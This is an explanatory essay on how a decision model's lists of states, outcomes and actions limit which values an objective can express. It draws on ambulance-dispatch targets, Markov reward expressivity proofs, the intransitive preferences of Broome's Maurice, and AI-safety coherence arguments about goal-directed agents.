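# How the choice of states, outcomes and actions shapes an agent's values

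## What are the parts of a decision model, and what does the claim say?

A decision model is a simplified description of a choice. It lists the things an agent can do, the circumstances the agent might face and the results that could follow, and it includes some way of ranking those results. The agent may be a person, a public body or a computer program. Economists, philosophers, engineers and AI researchers all build such models.

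Arguments about what an agent values are mostly about how it ranks outcomes, such as whether a company gives safety enough weight against profit, or whether programmers gave a robot the right reward. But before anyone can rank outcomes, somebody has to list the states, outcomes and actions in the model. If a hospital's planning model has no entry for pain, no choice of weights will make pain count in its own right. The claim is that the choice of what to list settles, in part or even entirely, what the agent can care about and how it will treat people.

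The lists of states, outcomes and actions that somebody uses to describe the decision together form the *representation*. The ranking is the *objective*, which may be a utility function, a reward function or a plainly stated goal.

### The decision table

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage introduced the standard layout for a single choice. Thoma's *Decision Theory* applies it to someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean.

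| | Boat is seaworthy | Boat is not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on a boat | Life on a boat, no storm damage (200) | Life on a boat, storm damage (20) |
| Stay in home town | Life as usual (100) | Life as usual (100) |

Each row is an *option*, an action the agent can choose, and the rows together make up the *menu*. Philosophers disagree about what makes an action a genuine option. Each column is a *state*, a description of how things stand in as much detail as the model includes. In this kind of table, the agent has no control over which state holds. Each cell holds an *outcome*, the result of taking that option in that state.

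The numbers in brackets are *utilities*, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. Most contemporary decision theorists take utilities to measure preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, though the classical utilitarians meant pleasure or happiness. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps matter. The encyclopedia gives two sets of utilities for a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Both rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as "dry and unencumbered", "dry but carrying an umbrella" and "wet", yet the walker should take the umbrella under one set and leave it at home under the other.

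An agent who does not know which state holds also needs a probability for each. To find the *expected utility* of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of the state that produces it, and add up the results:

EU(*A*) = *p*(*S*₁)·*u*(*O*₁) + *p*(*S*₂)·*u*(*O*₂) + … + *p*(*S*ₘ)·*u*(*O*ₘ)

Here *O*₁ is the outcome of option *A* in state *S*₁, and so on. According to expected utility theory, the agent should choose an option that maximizes this sum. If the would-be sailor thinks the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 110 and staying at home has one of 100, so she should live on the boat.

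The theory places no limit on what an agent may want and offers little guidance on which table to draw. The philosopher Richard Bradley, in *Decision Problems*, stresses that the same situation usually fits any number of tables, which differ in the features they pick out. In the encyclopedia's version of the framework, states, options and outcomes each form a *partition*, meaning that every possibility falls under exactly one state, one option and one outcome. A partition may be *fine*, with many small cells, or *coarse*, with a few large ones. Either way, each outcome gets a single utility, so all the possibilities inside it count as equally good.

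### Repeated choice

A table covers one decision. Where each choice affects the situation in which the next one arises, engineers use a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward that depends on the current state and action. A state must hold enough information that the past adds nothing to a forecast of the future. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

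E[ *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *α*·*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *α*²·*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ]

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, usually assumes a model of this form.

Maxwell, Henderson and Topaloglu (2013) built a decision model for choosing where idle ambulances should wait, in *Tuning Approximate Dynamic Programming Policies for Ambulance Redeployment via Direct Search*. They minimised costs instead of maximising rewards, which changes only the sign. They did not discount future costs, since a late ambulance next week is as bad as a late one today.

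A Markov decision process assigns reward to states and actions and has no separate list of outcomes. Anything the reward is supposed to depend on must therefore appear in the description of a state or an action.

### Why every model leaves things out

Savage's ideal was to leave out nothing relevant, so he thought a description of an outcome should cover "everything that might happen to the person". Thoma calls her own boat table "hopelessly underspecified" by that standard. She would also care whether her money lasted the year, and exactly how much she had, so the table would need a separate column for each sum she might have.

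Nobody can draw up the full version. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish more than a billion states, and each further feature doubles the number. In *The Value of Abstraction*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019) point out that as problems get larger, the time and experience needed to learn about the surroundings grow exponentially, as do the memory and thought needed to work out a plan. Their example is a hiker on the wrong side of a river at sunset, who thinks "cross the river, then walk towards the camp" without considering the angle of each leg. In ambulance planning, Maxwell and colleagues report that exact solutions are feasible only in simplified cases, such as a service with one or two ambulances. Their simulation of Edmonton, in Canada, had sixteen. Savage himself accepted that people reason about "small worlds", coarser versions of the full problem.

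*Decision Problems* treats how much to leave out of a decision table as a trade-off. A sparse table may omit something the decision depends on, while a detailed one takes more effort than the decision is worth. Bradley counts a feature as relevant if the probability or utility one might reasonably give it could change which option one chooses. Rain is relevant to carrying an umbrella, but a dust storm on Mars is not. He recognises that relevance in this sense depends on what matters to the decision maker. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the lists shape the values, because it suggests that people already had the values and drew up the lists to suit them.

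### State abstraction and action abstraction

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this sort of simplification abstraction. Abel (2019), in *Abstraction and RL*, gives the usual definition of a *state abstraction* as a function

φ : *S* → *S*_φ

from the original set of states *S* to a set *S*_φ that is normally much smaller. If φ sends two detailed states to the same coarse state, an agent that sees only coarse states has to treat them alike, and its policy will be the same in both. The hiker's "west of the river" covers thousands of places to stand. The same device works on the outcomes in a decision table, where φ sends many detailed results to one entry.

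*Action abstraction* changes the set of actions an agent can choose from. A designer may remove actions or bundle several small ones into a large one. The most prominent kind of bundle, such as "cross the bridge", has a condition for starting, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. Researchers call this an "option", but decision theorists use that word differently, so *skill* is a clearer name. Abel describes skills as typically enriching the set of actions, and the agent loses something only if the designer then removes the small steps. For example, a hiker who can choose "cross the bridge" but no smaller steps cannot turn back halfway.

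The ambulance model of Maxwell and colleagues involves both kinds of abstraction, and they say what they left out. Its states include where each call is and how long each crew has been busy, but not whether a busy crew is treating someone at the scene, driving to a hospital or handing a patient over. Human dispatchers often know this and use it. For example, if a crew at a nearby hospital has almost finished, a dispatcher may hold a call for that crew. The model also gives every call the same priority, unlike real services.

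The program's menu of actions is also short. When an ambulance comes free, the program sends it to one of a preset group of bases near its home base, and it cannot move any other vehicle. Maxwell and colleagues defend this limit partly because it reduces computing time and partly because they expected little gain from more elaborate moves. They add that crews regard redeployment as a nuisance at best. That last reason concerns staff welfare, which influenced the menu of actions but has no term in the objective.

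### An ambulance dispatcher

For example, a dispatcher might cover a town and the villages around it. Her model has two outcomes for an emergency call, "on time" if a crew arrives within eight minutes and "late" otherwise. In the notation above, with *t* for the response time in minutes, φ(*t*) is "on time" when *t* is 8 or less and "late" otherwise. A nine-minute wait and a forty-minute wait are therefore the same outcome. If two crews are both late, the outcome is also the same whether the patient lives or dies.

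She has to choose between two staffing plans. Plan A keeps all the crews in the town, and Plan B stations some of them in the villages. She has no other options, such as hiring another crew or teaching villagers to use a defibrillator. The states are the patterns of calls that might come in.

This case is invented but realistic. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, give "90% of urgent calls within eight minutes" as perhaps the most common standard for ambulance services. A survey they cite identified eighteen models for placing ambulances, and all of them relied on "coverage", meaning that a station either can reach a caller within the limit or cannot. Some versions allowed for the chance that no vehicle would be free, but the benefit to the patient still had only two values. Coverage is easy to explain, services already report it, and the resulting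 problems are easy to solve. Erkut and colleagues treated it as a stand-in for the real aim, survival. Maxwell and colleagues likewise gave their program a penalty of 1 for each call it could not reach in eight minutes and 0 for any other, partly because ambulance contracts usually have that form. They acknowledge that this gives no incentive to shorten a wait unless doing so brings it within eight minutes.

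The gap between the stand-in and the real aim seems to vary. Maxwell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which policies built on the eight-minute cost shortened response times across the whole range, including waits nowhere near the threshold. *Dynamic ambulance dispatching* (Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2016) tested a rule for choosing which ambulance to send. Compared with always sending the closest idle vehicle, the rule cut the fraction of late arrivals in one region by 18% but raised the average response time by 37%. On that evidence, the paper did not recommend it for practical use. If the researchers had recorded only whether each ambulance was on time or late, the rule would have looked like an improvement.

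Wales kept an eight-minute target from 1974 until 2025. When it announced the change, the Welsh Government (2025) said that a crew that arrived late had failed even if the patient survived, while a crew that arrived in time had met the target even if the patient died. As health secretary, Miles launched the replacement that June (*New ambulance performance framework and national handover taskforce*, 2025). The main measure for cardiac and respiratory arrests became the percentage of people whose heartbeat is restored and continues until they reach hospital. The framework still includes response times, and the NHS Wales Joint Commissioning Committee's *Emergency Ambulance Performance* (2026) lists a median of six to eight minutes, with crews reaching 90% of these calls in under twenty.

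The Welsh target left out survival for half a century, but people could still notice the omission. A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, judged the target no longer fit for purpose, and ministers added a new category. An agent that has only the model to go on can't notice what the model leaves out.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that representation shapes values has three versions that are easy to confuse. Each needs different evidence, and the questions that follow test each one.

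The most modest version of the claim is that the representation *limits* which values an objective can express. The dispatcher's utility function can rank "on time" above, below or level with "late", but it cannot rank a ten-minute wait above a forty-minute one, because the model has one entry for both. A proof can settle whether an objective can express a given value. How much that matters in practice is a separate question, since the experiments Maxwell and colleagues cite suggest that an agent can serve a value its objective cannot express.

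A stronger version of the claim is that the representation *tilts* behaviour across many possible objectives. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about what the dispatcher wants checks which plan each of many objectives favours. If the planners then split Plan B into three variants that serve different villages and have different results, some form of Plan B will probably be the best choice more often than before, because it has more variants that could be best. Plan A will still be the best choice for many objectives. The tilt is a change in the proportion of objectives that favour each plan, so it depends on which objectives the observer counts and how much weight each one gets.

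In its strongest form, the claim is that the representation completely determines the values, so that once the lists are complete, an objective adds nothing. The dispatcher's model is a counterexample to this claim taken literally, because a saboteur could use the same two outcomes and the same two plans but prefer "late". A defender might answer that nobody would build a model with an eight-minute cutoff except to get ambulances to people quickly. That is probably true, but then the builders' purpose determines the ranking, and they had that purpose before they chose the cutoff.

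## What can no objective express once two outcomes count as the same?

The modest version of the claim, that a representation limits which values an objective can express, has a short proof. If an abstraction φ sends two detailed outcomes *x* and *y* to the same coarse outcome, then

*u*(φ(*x*)) = *u*(φ(*y*))

whatever utility function *u* the designer chooses. The same goes for options. The expected utility of an option depends only on how much probability it gives to each coarse outcome, so two options that give the same probabilities get the same score, however different their detailed results. This doesn't depend on averaging. Any rule that ranks options by those probabilities alone, including a very cautious one, has to rank the two options level.

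A designer can therefore carry a ranking of detailed outcomes over to the coarse model exactly when the ranking is indifferent between all the outcomes in each class. A designer who does care about the differences might try an average instead. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the reward for a coarse state as a weighted sum of the rewards for the detailed states inside it. This may summarize the detailed rewards well, but it still assigns the same reward to all of those states.

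### The dispatcher's two plans

Suppose the dispatcher's Plan A puts every crew in the town and reaches 80% of calls in 7 minutes and the other 20% in 40 minutes. Plan B puts some crews in the villages and reaches 75% of calls in 7 minutes and the other 25% in 10 minutes. Plan C is Plan B with the village crews in the wrong villages. Suppose also that 30% of patients survive a 7-minute wait, 20% survive a 10-minute wait and none survive a 40-minute wait.

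| Per 100 calls | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | On time | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 24 |
| Plan B | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 27.5 |
| Plan C | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 22.5 |

Plan B saves the most people. But the dispatcher's model has only "on time" and "late", and on those outcomes the difference between the first two plans is

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.05 × [*u*(on time) − *u*(late)]

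Plan A therefore scores higher under every objective that prefers "on time" to "late". If the dispatcher raises the penalty for lateness because she is worried about the villages, Plan A's lead widens. Plan A also stays ahead if she gives "late" the average survival rate of late patients, because that average is between 0% and 20% whatever weights she uses, and the rate for patients reached on time is 30%.

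Only objectives that reward lateness favour Plan B. A dispatcher with such an objective would pick the right plan for a terrible reason. She would also be indifferent between Plan B and Plan C, although five more people in every hundred die under Plan C, because no objective on these two outcomes can distinguish the two plans.

These survival rates are invented and generous. Erkut and colleagues quote a formula that De Maio and colleagues estimated from cardiac arrests in Ontario. The formula gives survival rates of about 7.5% after 7 minutes, 3.6% after 10 and almost zero after 40. At those rates, Plan A saves about 6.0 people per hundred and Plan B about 6.5, so Plan B still saves more, but by a smaller margin.

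Erkut and colleagues also measured the effect of the merging using data from Edmonton, with 180 places where calls arise and 16 possible station sites. They compared the sites that maximise coverage with those that maximise expected survivors. Depending on the number of stations, the coverage sites gave up to 7.7% fewer survivors. Thirteen stations were enough to cover every call, so a fourteenth added nothing to the coverage score, although a well-placed one would have saved more people. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* concluded that the eight-minute target, without more direct measures of how patients fared, had skewed the way ambulance trusts managed their work. According to *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026), services and researchers still often use such thresholds, though several newer models maximise survival.

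An objective that keeps outcomes separate can still weigh them badly. In the Edmonton comparison, the sites that minimise average response time did even worse than the coverage sites, with up to 23.5% fewer survivors than the best sites. Average response time distinguishes every minute, but it counts a 20-minute wait as twice as bad as a 10-minute one, when few patients survive either. Once the model included survival, though, the exact survival rates hardly mattered. Erkut and colleagues tried three survival curves, one of them half the height of another, and got identical sites from all three.

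### The same side in both corridors

In a sequence of choices, a coarse state can merge different histories. Many reinforcement-learning researchers have assumed that reward can express any task. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives at each step.

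Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. She can use only a *Markov reward*, which depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. Alice can define the task by dividing Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses this task if all the acceptable policies earn the same expected total and every unacceptable policy earns less. Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and tasks, no Markov reward does this.

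Their main example has two states and two actions. To make it concrete, imagine a hospital robot that goes down one corridor and then a second on each trip, keeping either left or right. The staff don't mind which side it takes, provided it takes the same side in both corridors, so that they know where to walk. The state records which corridor the robot is in and nothing else. The acceptable policies are left–left and right–right. (In the original, the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states, but swapping the names of the actions in one state turns one version into the other.)

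Alice sets four rewards, one for each side of each corridor. Left–left and right–right together collect each reward exactly once, and so do left–right and right–left. The two pairs therefore have the same combined total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting the second corridor doesn't change this, because it reduces both totals equally.

That arithmetic works because the robot always visits both corridors. Abel and colleagues' general proof uses *policy improvement*, a standard result that also covers environments where the agent's action affects where it goes next. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state produces a policy that is at least as good from every state. Suppose that some reward favoured only the matching policies, and that left–left were optimal. If right–right is not optimal, changing the action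 in one corridor must produce a policy at least as good, but the only possible results are left–right and right–left, which are supposed to be worse. If right–right is also optimal, both sides are optimal choices in each corridor, so the mixed policies are optimal too. Either way, no reward can favour only the matching policies. More generally, it must be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy.

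*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for the case where "acceptable" means "optimal". Alice must be able to list the good actions for each state separately, and every combination of actions from those lists must be acceptable. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition. Requiring a player to choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also fails it, because a reward that makes all three optimal also makes every other mixture of them optimal.

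Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The corridor example is therefore not an isolated case. But the sets were drawn at random rather than chosen by someone who wanted those tasks done, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a real designer would face the problem.

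### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. A history is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. They proved that a Markov reward can express those preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms, and they formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

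- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- Independence: mixing *A* and *B* with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, then some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
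- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step *t* in front of both *A* and *B* multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms give every history a utility. That is already enough for a reward of a kind, since one can define the reward for a new step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But the size of that reward may depend on the entire history. With the fifth axiom, the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* takes the form

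*u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)·*u*(*h*)

in which the reward *r*(*t*) depends only on the step itself.

The corridor task breaks the fifth axiom. Under that axiom, a first step can weaken or remove a preference about what comes next, but it cannot reverse the preference or create one from indifference. The staff want the robot to keep left in the second corridor if it kept left in the first, and right if it kept right. No single preference about the second corridor fits both cases.

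Alice might get around this by using several rewards at once. Bowling and colleagues note that rewards with several components, the subject of *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), are strictly more expressive than a single reward but violate at least one of the axioms. For the robot, Alice could award one point for keeping left in the first corridor and subtract one for keeping left in the second. She could add a second score with the signs reversed and require that neither total fall below zero. Left–left and right–right meet both requirements, and each of the mismatched policies fails one.

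But a robot that tosses a coin in each corridor also averages zero on both scores, even though it changes sides half the time. It keeps left on half its trips in each corridor, just like a robot that tosses one coin per trip and sticks to the result. The expected total of a Markov reward depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, so no number of such rewards can distinguish the two robots, for the same reason that no objective on "on time" and "late" can distinguish Plan B from Plan C.

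### Rewards as a language

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to sentences. On their account, a reward function is syntax, and its meaning is a set of preferences over policies. Doubling every reward doesn't change the preferences, much as two sentences can describe the same event in different words. The corridor task is then a set of preferences that no Markov reward function can express.

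The 2021 theorem is only that some environments have inexpressible tasks. Its informal statement, that every finite environment has one, is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses whichever set of acceptable actions Alice chooses.

Abel and Ho also list other ways of writing goals and class several as more expressive than Markov reward, including temporal logic, which can refer to the order of events. They say researchers have arguably chosen the standard form because it makes a policy's value easy to compute. If so, convenience has had some influence on which goals people write down.

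The paper's comparison can be extended by treating the states and outcomes as vocabulary. The paper is mostly about grammar, meaning the rules for combining rewards. A better grammar can handle the corridors, because "the same side as before" refers to actions the model already includes, but it can't help the dispatcher, whose states and outcomes don't include a forty-minute wait.

### Adding memory to the state

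Alice could solve the problem in the corridor example by enlarging the state. She can replace "second corridor" with two states, "second corridor, after keeping left" and "second corridor, after keeping right", then give a reward of 1 for keeping to the same side again and 0 for everything else. Only a robot that stays on one side collects the reward on every trip, and the robot that tosses a coin in each corridor collects it half the time. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved the original example by constructing extra states in this way.

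*Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, described a repair that predates the theorem. It considers an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. If the state records only that coffee has just arrived, requested and unrequested coffee look the same. The paper therefore writes the reward as a formula about the past, such as "coffee now, and a request within the last *k* steps". An algorithm then works out what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to hold now, and adds the relevant history to each state. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policies solve the original problem. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) similarly pairs each state of the environment with the state of a small automaton that tracks what has happened.

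Storing an agent's whole history can require a very large number of states. A robot that passes through twenty corridors could produce over a million different records of left and right, but to stay on one side it only needs to remember the side it took first. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) finds a comparable reduction when a designer combines several objectives that discount the future at different rates. Storing whole histories makes the number of states grow exponentially with their length, but one extra number per objective is enough.

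So the reply is right, and it supports the modest claim. Wanting the robot to stay on one side was coherent, but Alice could not express that preference as a Markov reward until she changed how the state was defined.

The reply also lends some support to the view that values come first. Bacchus and colleagues start with the reward formula and derive the states from it. A designer who didn't care whether anyone had asked for coffee would have had no reason to record requests. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise starts with preferences over full histories, then looks for a smaller state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes agents that discover which features of the past to add, without knowing beforehand what earns a reward. But those agents learn from rewards that already depend on the past, so somebody or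 something must have been keeping track of the past.

Memory works for the robot because its history includes the side it took. The dispatcher's model never included how many minutes each patient waited, so even with a perfect log of every call, she would need a new measurement to distinguish late patients who waited ten minutes from those who waited forty.

But the dispatcher's own model doesn't have to include that measurement. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and calculates the reward from those observations. A health authority could score the dispatcher's plans by counting survivors in hospital records. After trying both plans, the dispatcher could learn that Plan B scores higher, even if her own model still called all the slow responses "late". The description an objective uses therefore limits the values it can express, and the agent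 may be acting on a different description.

Some goals still can't be expressed with a richer state. Suppose the dispatcher wants as many survivors as possible, provided that overtime averages no more than ten hours a week. Plan B would save more people than Plan A, but it needs fourteen hours of overtime and Plan A needs eight, so she prefers Plan A. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether she uses her chosen plan or a skeleton service with no overtime. The average falls to four hours with Plan A and seven with Plan B, both within the limit, so she now prefers Plan B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. Describing each week in more detail won't remove the reversal unless the outcome includes the coin toss itself, because the limit applies to an average over the ways the week could go.

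## What happens when outcomes are distinguished as finely as possible?

Alice could ask the hospital robot to keep to one side only after she had split the second corridor into two states. If she split everything as finely as possible, she could express any value at all as an objective, but then saying that an agent maximises an objective would no longer rule out any behaviour. Philosophers ran into this problem while arguing about which preferences are irrational, and AI researchers ran into it again while arguing about whether advanced AI would pursue goals.

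### Maurice and the polite guest

In his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who has to choose between pairs of holidays. Between home and Rome, Maurice stays at home, because cities bore him. Between Rome and mountaineering he picks Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But between mountaineering and home he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.) With ≻ for "preferred to", his preferences are

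home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity. No utility function on these three outcomes can represent them, because home would need a higher utility than itself.

Maurice can answer that "home" is really two outcomes, and that he ranks them like this:

home having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home having refused mountaineering

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this ranking. Maurice makes exactly the same choices as before, but the cycle has gone.

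Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest picks one of two desserts and her host eats the other. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her preferences are *menu-dependent*, meaning that how she ranks an option depends on what else is on the menu. If the outcomes record only which fruit she eats, her choices form a cycle and no objective can express her politeness. The cycle disappears if the outcomes also record what she leaves for the host.

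### The emptiness problem

Both of those splits seem reasonable. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives an example of one that doesn't. An investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return, prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. His only explanation is that he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. But Herb can split the outcomes as Maurice did, putting "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" at the top of his ranking and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom.

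Any pattern of choices between pairs can be made consistent by describing each outcome as "*A* when the alternative was *B*". Each outcome then appears in only one choice, so no two choices can conflict. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person picks and 0 to whatever they turn down represents all the choices. Maurice's three holidays become six outcomes, and his preferences over them are transitive, but they would have been transitive even if he had settled each pair by tossing a coin. Under this description, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, which is called the *emptiness problem*.

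In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues against a view he names after David Hume. He defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some sets of preferences are irrational together, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Decision theorists who treat the axioms as rules of rationality usually hold a view like this. Broome concludes that if everyone may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, the moderate Humean can't forbid any pattern of choices, and her position becomes the same as the extreme view that no set of preferences is irrational.

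His remedy is to count two outcomes as different only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, a theorist can allow every split but require people to be indifferent when the difference gives them no good reason for a preference. If staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes. Herb has a much weaker case for a split, since a Fiat share pays the same whatever the alternative.

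The drawback of this remedy is that somebody must judge which differences are worth caring about before anyone can list the outcomes. A Humean can't make that judgement, because it means calling a single preference irrational. The remedy also requires values to come before the representation, which critics of the claim say happens anyway.

### Can the axioms do without that judgement?

James Dreier tried to save the moderate view in 1996 by asking Maurice about choices he could never face. If Maurice's new ranking is transitive, he must prefer "home having refused Rome" to mountaineering. He can't choose between those two, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying home means refusing it. But he can imagine a choice between them in which staying home wouldn't be cowardly. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent, so transitivity still rules out some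 preferences.

Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She prefers skiing to staying at home, and Rome to skiing, but a trip to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer "home having refused Rome" to skiing, so she fails the test, yet her choices make sense. Dreier could reply that the outcome to split is "Rome" rather than "home". That seems logically right to me, but it means that people would have to check many imaginary choices before anyone could call them consistent. Filipović has the opposite worry, that the test is too easy to pass, because Herb could sincerely say that he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen.

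Mamou's own defence is that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. When a textbook offers bets on the colour of a ball, it lists the outcomes as sums of money. This makes sense only if we assume the bettor cares about the money and not the colours. Mamou thinks every description of a decision rests on a similar assumption, that it includes everything relevant the agent cares about. Maurice can't make that assumption about both of his lists. He is irrational if the three-outcome list is complete, but not if the four-outcome list is. The axioms apply only after somebody has chosen a list, so a separate theory would be needed to determine which list is right.

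One version of decision theory might seem to escape this. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, advice doesn't depend on how finely one divides the possibilities, because the desirability of a coarse outcome is an average of the finer ones:

Des(home) = Des(home, cowardly) · P(cowardly | home) + Des(home, not cowardly) · P(not cowardly | home)

With the utilities above and even odds, plain "home" scores 1.5, between Rome at 2 and mountaineering at 1. This ranking is transitive, but it doesn't match Maurice's preferences. If he followed it, he would go to Rome when he would rather stay at home, and stay at home when he would rather climb. Mamou expects Maurice to reply that "home" never accurately described his choice. Jeffrey's formula doesn't settle whether he is entitled to say so.

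Filipović doubts that a separate theory could fill the gap. If the theory distinguishes outcomes by what the agent cares about, Herb can say that he cares very much which shares are next to Fiat. The agent's interests would then determine both what the outcomes are and how they rank, so a conflict would rarely remain. If the theory sets aside some of what the agent cares about, that needs a justification. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly justifies splitting the outcome. If it does, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. If it doesn't, Maurice may reasonably ask why he should ignore something he minds.

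Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity applies only to some kinds of decision. Maurice's intransitive preferences about holidays could then be acceptable, while Herb's about shares would still be irrational. But deciding where transitivity applies also requires a judgement about what matters in each kind of decision.

On any of these proposals, consistency alone is not enough to determine the list of outcomes. In Maurice's case, his dread of cowardice determines it. He had that dread before anyone drew up a list, so his story supports the view that values come first. Whether he seems irrational also depends on who draws up the list. An economist who recorded only his destinations would see the same kind of cycle as in Herb's shares and might judge the two men equally irrational.

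### Any behaviour maximises something

In AI safety, *coherence arguments* are meant to show that whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving those things consistent numerical values, called utilities, and maximising the expected total. Some people have inferred from these arguments that advanced AI will be *goal-directed*, consistently acting to make certain outcomes more likely, and that this could be dangerous. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. Grace (2021) sets out his objection and then answers it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

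Take any policy that picks a definite action after every possible history. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Over a fixed number of steps, the policy scores 1 every time, and an agent that departs from it at any point scores less. A robot that just twitches on the floor therefore perfectly maximises the utility function built from its own twitches. This is Herb's trick again, using what had happened up to then instead of what the alternative was. Each history counts as a separate situation, so what the robot does in one can't be inconsistent with what it does in another.

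Coherence arguments often rely on stories in which an inconsistent agent pays for a series of trades and ends up back where it began. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. An airline could claim to have tricked her, but if the outcomes include the whole journey, she got the short trip to Paris and back that she wanted.

Alice's repair to the robot's states works the same way on a smaller scale. If every outcome included the entire past instead of one fact about it, she could express every policy, including many that nobody wants. Shah concluded, correctly as a matter of logic, that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself make an agent goal-directed or dangerous.

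Grace accepts the logic but thinks it settles less than people suppose. She argues that coherence could make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. She also distinguishes how an agent looks from how it works. For example, suppose an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, switches to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for more or less what it had at $5. An observer could explain this by saying the program likes agreeing to things. But if its choices actually come from preferences for a membership, a better membership and more money, weighted differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and both the program and its makers have a reason to correct the weights.

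Grace expects such corrections to make an agent less wasteful but otherwise leave it much as it was. An agent that has been giving anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start preferring one exact sequence of trades. Grace presents this as a guess and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. She notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

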